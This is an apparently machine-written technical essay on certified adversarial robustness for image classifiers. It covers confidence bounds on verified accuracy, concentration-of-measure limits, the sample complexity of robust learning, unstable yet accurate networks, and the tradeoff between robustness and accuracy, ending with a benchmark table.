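One of the VNN-COMP classifiers correctly labelled 66.0% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and had a certificate for them at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Let q be the share of all images from the same source that would pass this test. If the test images are independent random draws, the number K that pass out of n follows a binomial distribution:

P(K ≥ k) = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

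If k of n test images pass, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true pass rate is the value q at which the probability of k or more passes is 5%. Any smaller pass rate would make such a result less likely. With k = 6,600 and n = 10,000, the bound is 65.2%. If all n images pass, the bound satisfies qⁿ = 0.05, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The calculation assumes that the developers fixed the model and the radius before they saw these images. If they picked the best of many models on the same test set, the bound is too optimistic.

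We also can't tell from the bound whether the next image is one of the 65%. The best way to find out is to run the verifier on each image as it arrives. This is often practical with a Lipschitz certificate, but branch and bound may be too slow. Neither method proves that the new image's label is right.

A change in the data voids the bound on the share of future inputs that pass. Suppose 95% of the test images show daylight scenes, of which 69% pass, and 5% show night scenes, of which 9% pass. The overall share is 66%. If half of the future images show night scenes, the share falls to 39%, although every certificate already issued is still valid. If no event's probability changes by more than t, a weaker guarantee holds because the share that passes falls by at most t, but t is usually unknown.

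In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) choose networks for new kinds of input by training several independently and using a verifier to measure how far the networks' decisions can differ on those inputs. Networks that agree with the others are more likely to generalise well, and the method outperformed gradient-based ones on three control tasks, including internet congestion control. However, agreement doesn't prove correctness, because the networks may all have learned the same mistake. More generally, an input outside the certified set can have a valid certificate for a wrong label.

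### Small error regions in high dimensions

For many high-dimensional distributions, most inputs are close to a mistake even if the model is wrong on only 1% of inputs.

Suppose an input has d coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and the model is wrong whenever the first coordinate is above 2.33, which happens with probability 1%. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, and each of these is within 2.33 of an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other error region of the same probability has a smaller share of inputs within a given distance of it. So for an error region of any shape with probability 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65.

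These distances don't depend on d, but the length of a typical input is about √d, or about 55 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. For a model with a 1% error rate, a change of 2.33, about 4% of that length, is therefore enough to take half of all inputs to an error. If photographs were distributed like this, no such model could have an exact-in-the-ball accuracy above 50% at that radius, however good the verifier.

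Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the argument to any distribution that concentrates, meaning that most inputs lie close to every set containing half of them. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from such a set. If the model's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of an error. The proof is by contradiction:

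1. Suppose that at least half of all inputs are further than b from every error, and call this set S.
2. Since S contains at least half of the inputs, at most a share α(b) of them lie further than b from S.
3. The error region has a larger share than α(b), so some error lies within b of S.
4. But S contains only inputs that are further than b from every error, which is a contradiction.

The proof does not rely on any property of neural networks, so a new architecture cannot avoid the conclusion. Distributions that concentrate include uniform ones on spheres and cubes, and lists whose entries are independent. For lists of 10,000 random zeros and ones, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that changing about 117 entries can raise the risk from 1% to 50%, and changing about 234 can raise it to 99%. By comparison, two random lists differ in about 5,000 entries.

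In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on an artificial task. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, so its error rate is very probably below 1.5 in ten million. An attack still found errors by moving points along their own sphere, which never changed the right answer. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

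### Do the bounds apply to photographs?

The bound does not apply to a model with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Their second network rotates the input, squares each coordinate and compares a weighted sum of the squares with 1. It makes no errors exactly when all 500 weights are between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, every weight was in that range. After training on one million, the network also made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its weights were outside the range, so it must get some inputs wrong.

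When Gilmer and colleagues started with correct weights and continued training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training kept reducing the average loss while the worst-case loss increased.

We can prove that no errors remain for the spheres by checking the weights, but there is no comparable check for photographs because nobody can write down the reference function.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) generalises a different kind of bound, which depends on how far one class would have to move to match the other and applies even to models without ordinary errors. Suppose every cat picture has its own dog picture within a distance of 2r, and both classes are equally common. An attacker who can move each picture by r can turn both members of a pair into the same halfway image. If each picture keeps its original label, any classifier is wrong at least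 half the time. This argument doesn't limit exact-in-the-ball robustness, which compares the output at the halfway image with the right answer for that image.

Real data also may not concentrate. Suppose the inputs form 100 tight clusters, each at least 10 units from the others, and the model is wrong on exactly one cluster. Its error rate is 1%, but inputs in the other 99 clusters need not have any errors nearby. Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds don't cover distributions of images or voices, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images concentrate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

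Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got around the unknown distribution by adding Gaussian noise to real images. The noisy copies of an image follow a Gaussian distribution, so the inequality applies to them exactly. If the model mislabels a share μ of the copies and the noise has standard deviation σ, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

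−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The five models compared with this limit already had measured distances close to it. At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require the error rate in noise to be below about three in ten million.

The same formula, applied to the original image, gives the distance to the nearest error if the model's boundary is flat. The model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph (σ = 0.08) "miniature poodle". The noisy copies were about 31 away from the photograph, but the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of only 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, for which any wrong label counted, found an error at 0.024, so the flat boundary is only a rough model.

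The same expression is the certified radius that randomized smoothing gives when the base model labels a share 1 − μ of the noisy copies correctly. Yet half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an input that the base model gets wrong. Both statements are true because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier's predictions, not the base model's.

### How much data does robust learning need?

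Ordinary learning theory has guarantees that hold for every distribution, as long as the training and test data come from the same one. Gourdeau proves that, except in trivial cases, no such guarantee is possible for exact-in-the-ball robustness on inputs made of zeros and ones, even if an attacker can change only one entry.

The earlier example of lists whose first two entries are always equal shows why. Two rules fit the data, one returning the first entry and the other the second. Every list in the data is one change away from a list that begins 0, 1, where the rules disagree, so whatever a model returns there is wrong under one of them. The model therefore has an exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 50% at radius 1 under at least one rule, even if it labels every list in the data correctly.

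Gourdeau restores learnability by assuming that nearby inputs have similar probabilities. Under this assumption, lists that begin 0, 1 can't be missing from the data if lists that begin 1, 1 are common. The assumption also means that if the attacker can change at most about log n of the n entries, a learner needs only a moderate number of examples for several simple families of rules, including rules that require several conditions to hold at once.

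For larger changes, the number of training examples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of entries the attacker can change. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if 40 conditions all hold, and each holds independently half the time. Only one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, is a "yes", so a training set of realistic size will contain none, and a model can't learn from it which conditions matter. A model that always answers "no" will be right on almost all ordinary data. But 56% of inputs already meet at least 20 of the conditions, so an attacker can make the right answer "yes" for them by changing at most 20 entries, and the model will then be wrong.

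Asking people to label points near the training examples doesn't remove this exponential growth. It does help to ask a stronger question, which is whether the model and the reference function agree everywhere within a given distance of an example and, if not, where they differ. Gourdeau gives algorithms that work for any distribution when that distance equals the distance the attacker can move an input, but when it is smaller, learning without assumptions about the distribution is impossible for many families of rules. With real-valued inputs, learning even a linear classifier may take an unlimited number of these questions unless the attacker's precision is limited.

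A verifier could answer such questions if the reference function were a written specification. For photographs, people would have to judge every image in the perturbation set.

These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee in advance. A particular model may still be robust, and a verifier may still be able to prove that the model's output is constant around a particular input.

### Accurate networks that are unstable

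*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that stable and unstable networks can both be perfectly accurate on training and test data. For a one-dimensional example, suppose every input of class 0 is at 0 and every input of class 1 is at 0.5. A model with its boundary at 0.25 makes no errors, and neither does a model that returns 1 only for inputs of 0.5 or more. But the second model changes its answer if an input at 0.5 decreases even slightly.

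The theorem constructs similar distributions in many dimensions. For 10,000 training and test points, it implies that, with probability about 1 − e⁻⁵⁰, a network that makes no errors on these points can be unstable on at least 45% of them. Nearly every small random change to such a point changes the label the network assigns. A stable network with the same architecture also makes no errors, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one.

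Keeping the weights or the Lipschitz constant small doesn't solve this. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any label.

A verifier would detect the problem, though. In the one-dimensional example, the input 0.5 lies on the second model's boundary, so the certified radius there is zero. This part of the theorem is a reason to check stability separately from accuracy.

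The theorem also covers networks that are stable around every available data point but unstable around a future one with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of input dimensions and k depends on the distribution. With n = 20 and k = 1, this is about one in two million, so 10,000 points would all pass a stability check 99.5% of the time. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the number of points that must be certified to minimise the risk grows exponentially with n.

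The binomial bound still holds in this case. After 10,000 successes, it puts the failure rate below about 0.03%, and the true rate is much lower. Whether that is low enough depends on how serious a failure would be. Certifying each new input before using the output would also catch the unstable inputs, but it wouldn't show that the labels for the other inputs are right.

The theorem uses distributions constructed to have data exactly on the network's boundary, so it doesn't show how often ordinary networks behave this way. It also doesn't cover networks with classical sigmoid activation functions.

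### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Results on concentration of measure suggest that a model must make fewer errors to become more robust, but in practice, training for robustness usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Ford and colleagues point out that both can hold because existing models may be far from the theoretical limit. They also found that training against attacks improved accuracy on noisy images.

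The theoretical dispute began in 2019, when Tsipras and colleagues described a classification task in which robustness and accuracy conflict. In a small example of the same kind of conflict, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. Each of 100 weak features equals 0.2 times the label plus standard Gaussian noise. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 20 or −20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

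If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.4, the average sum for label +1 can fall from 20 to −20, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A model that uses only the sign of the strong feature is unaffected by the attack, but it is right only 90% of the time. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with the explanation that this conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because some features help prediction but are sensitive to small changes.

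The conflict depends on how large the changes are. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the sum moves by at most 1, and the model that uses the weak features is still right 97.1% of the time. The attack of size 0.4 is harmful because it makes one label's weak features look like the other's, while the original label still counts as right.

Preetum Nakkiran instead blamed models that are too simple. For one task, he proved that every linear classifier satisfies

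robust risk + (ordinary risk)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0,

so a linear model with almost no ordinary errors fails under almost every attack. A more complex model may avoid this.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) supports this view for two-class problems. It compares the most robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error rate. If the model can have any shape and the attacker can move inputs by ε, the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class are at most a constant times √ε apart. This bound improves to a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions, and it hardly shrinks with ε when d is in the thousands.

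The result concerns the position of the boundary and doesn't directly give a loss of test accuracy. Its finite-data version is also far from practical, because it requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. So the theorem shows that the conflict disappears for small enough changes and flexible enough models, but not that anyone can train such a model at the radii researchers use. Similarly, the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured shows that an accurate and robust classifier could exist, but not how to find it.

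*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy 186 image classifiers lost on unaltered images by being trained to resist attacks. The table compares their accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers. The last column includes only the 90 models that could be compared with an ordinary classifier of exactly the same architecture.

| Images and size of attack | Robust models | Average accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture |
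|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the better measure of how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary models often use a different architecture from the robust ones. Even so, differences in training data and methods may account for part of the gap. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the averages include many weak ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average only 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model.

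The comparison shows that existing robust models are generally less accurate than ordinary ones, but not that this loss is unavoidable, since a better training method could reduce it. Only one of the 90 exact matches was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most accurate robust system, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, was 4.3 points below the best ordinary model.
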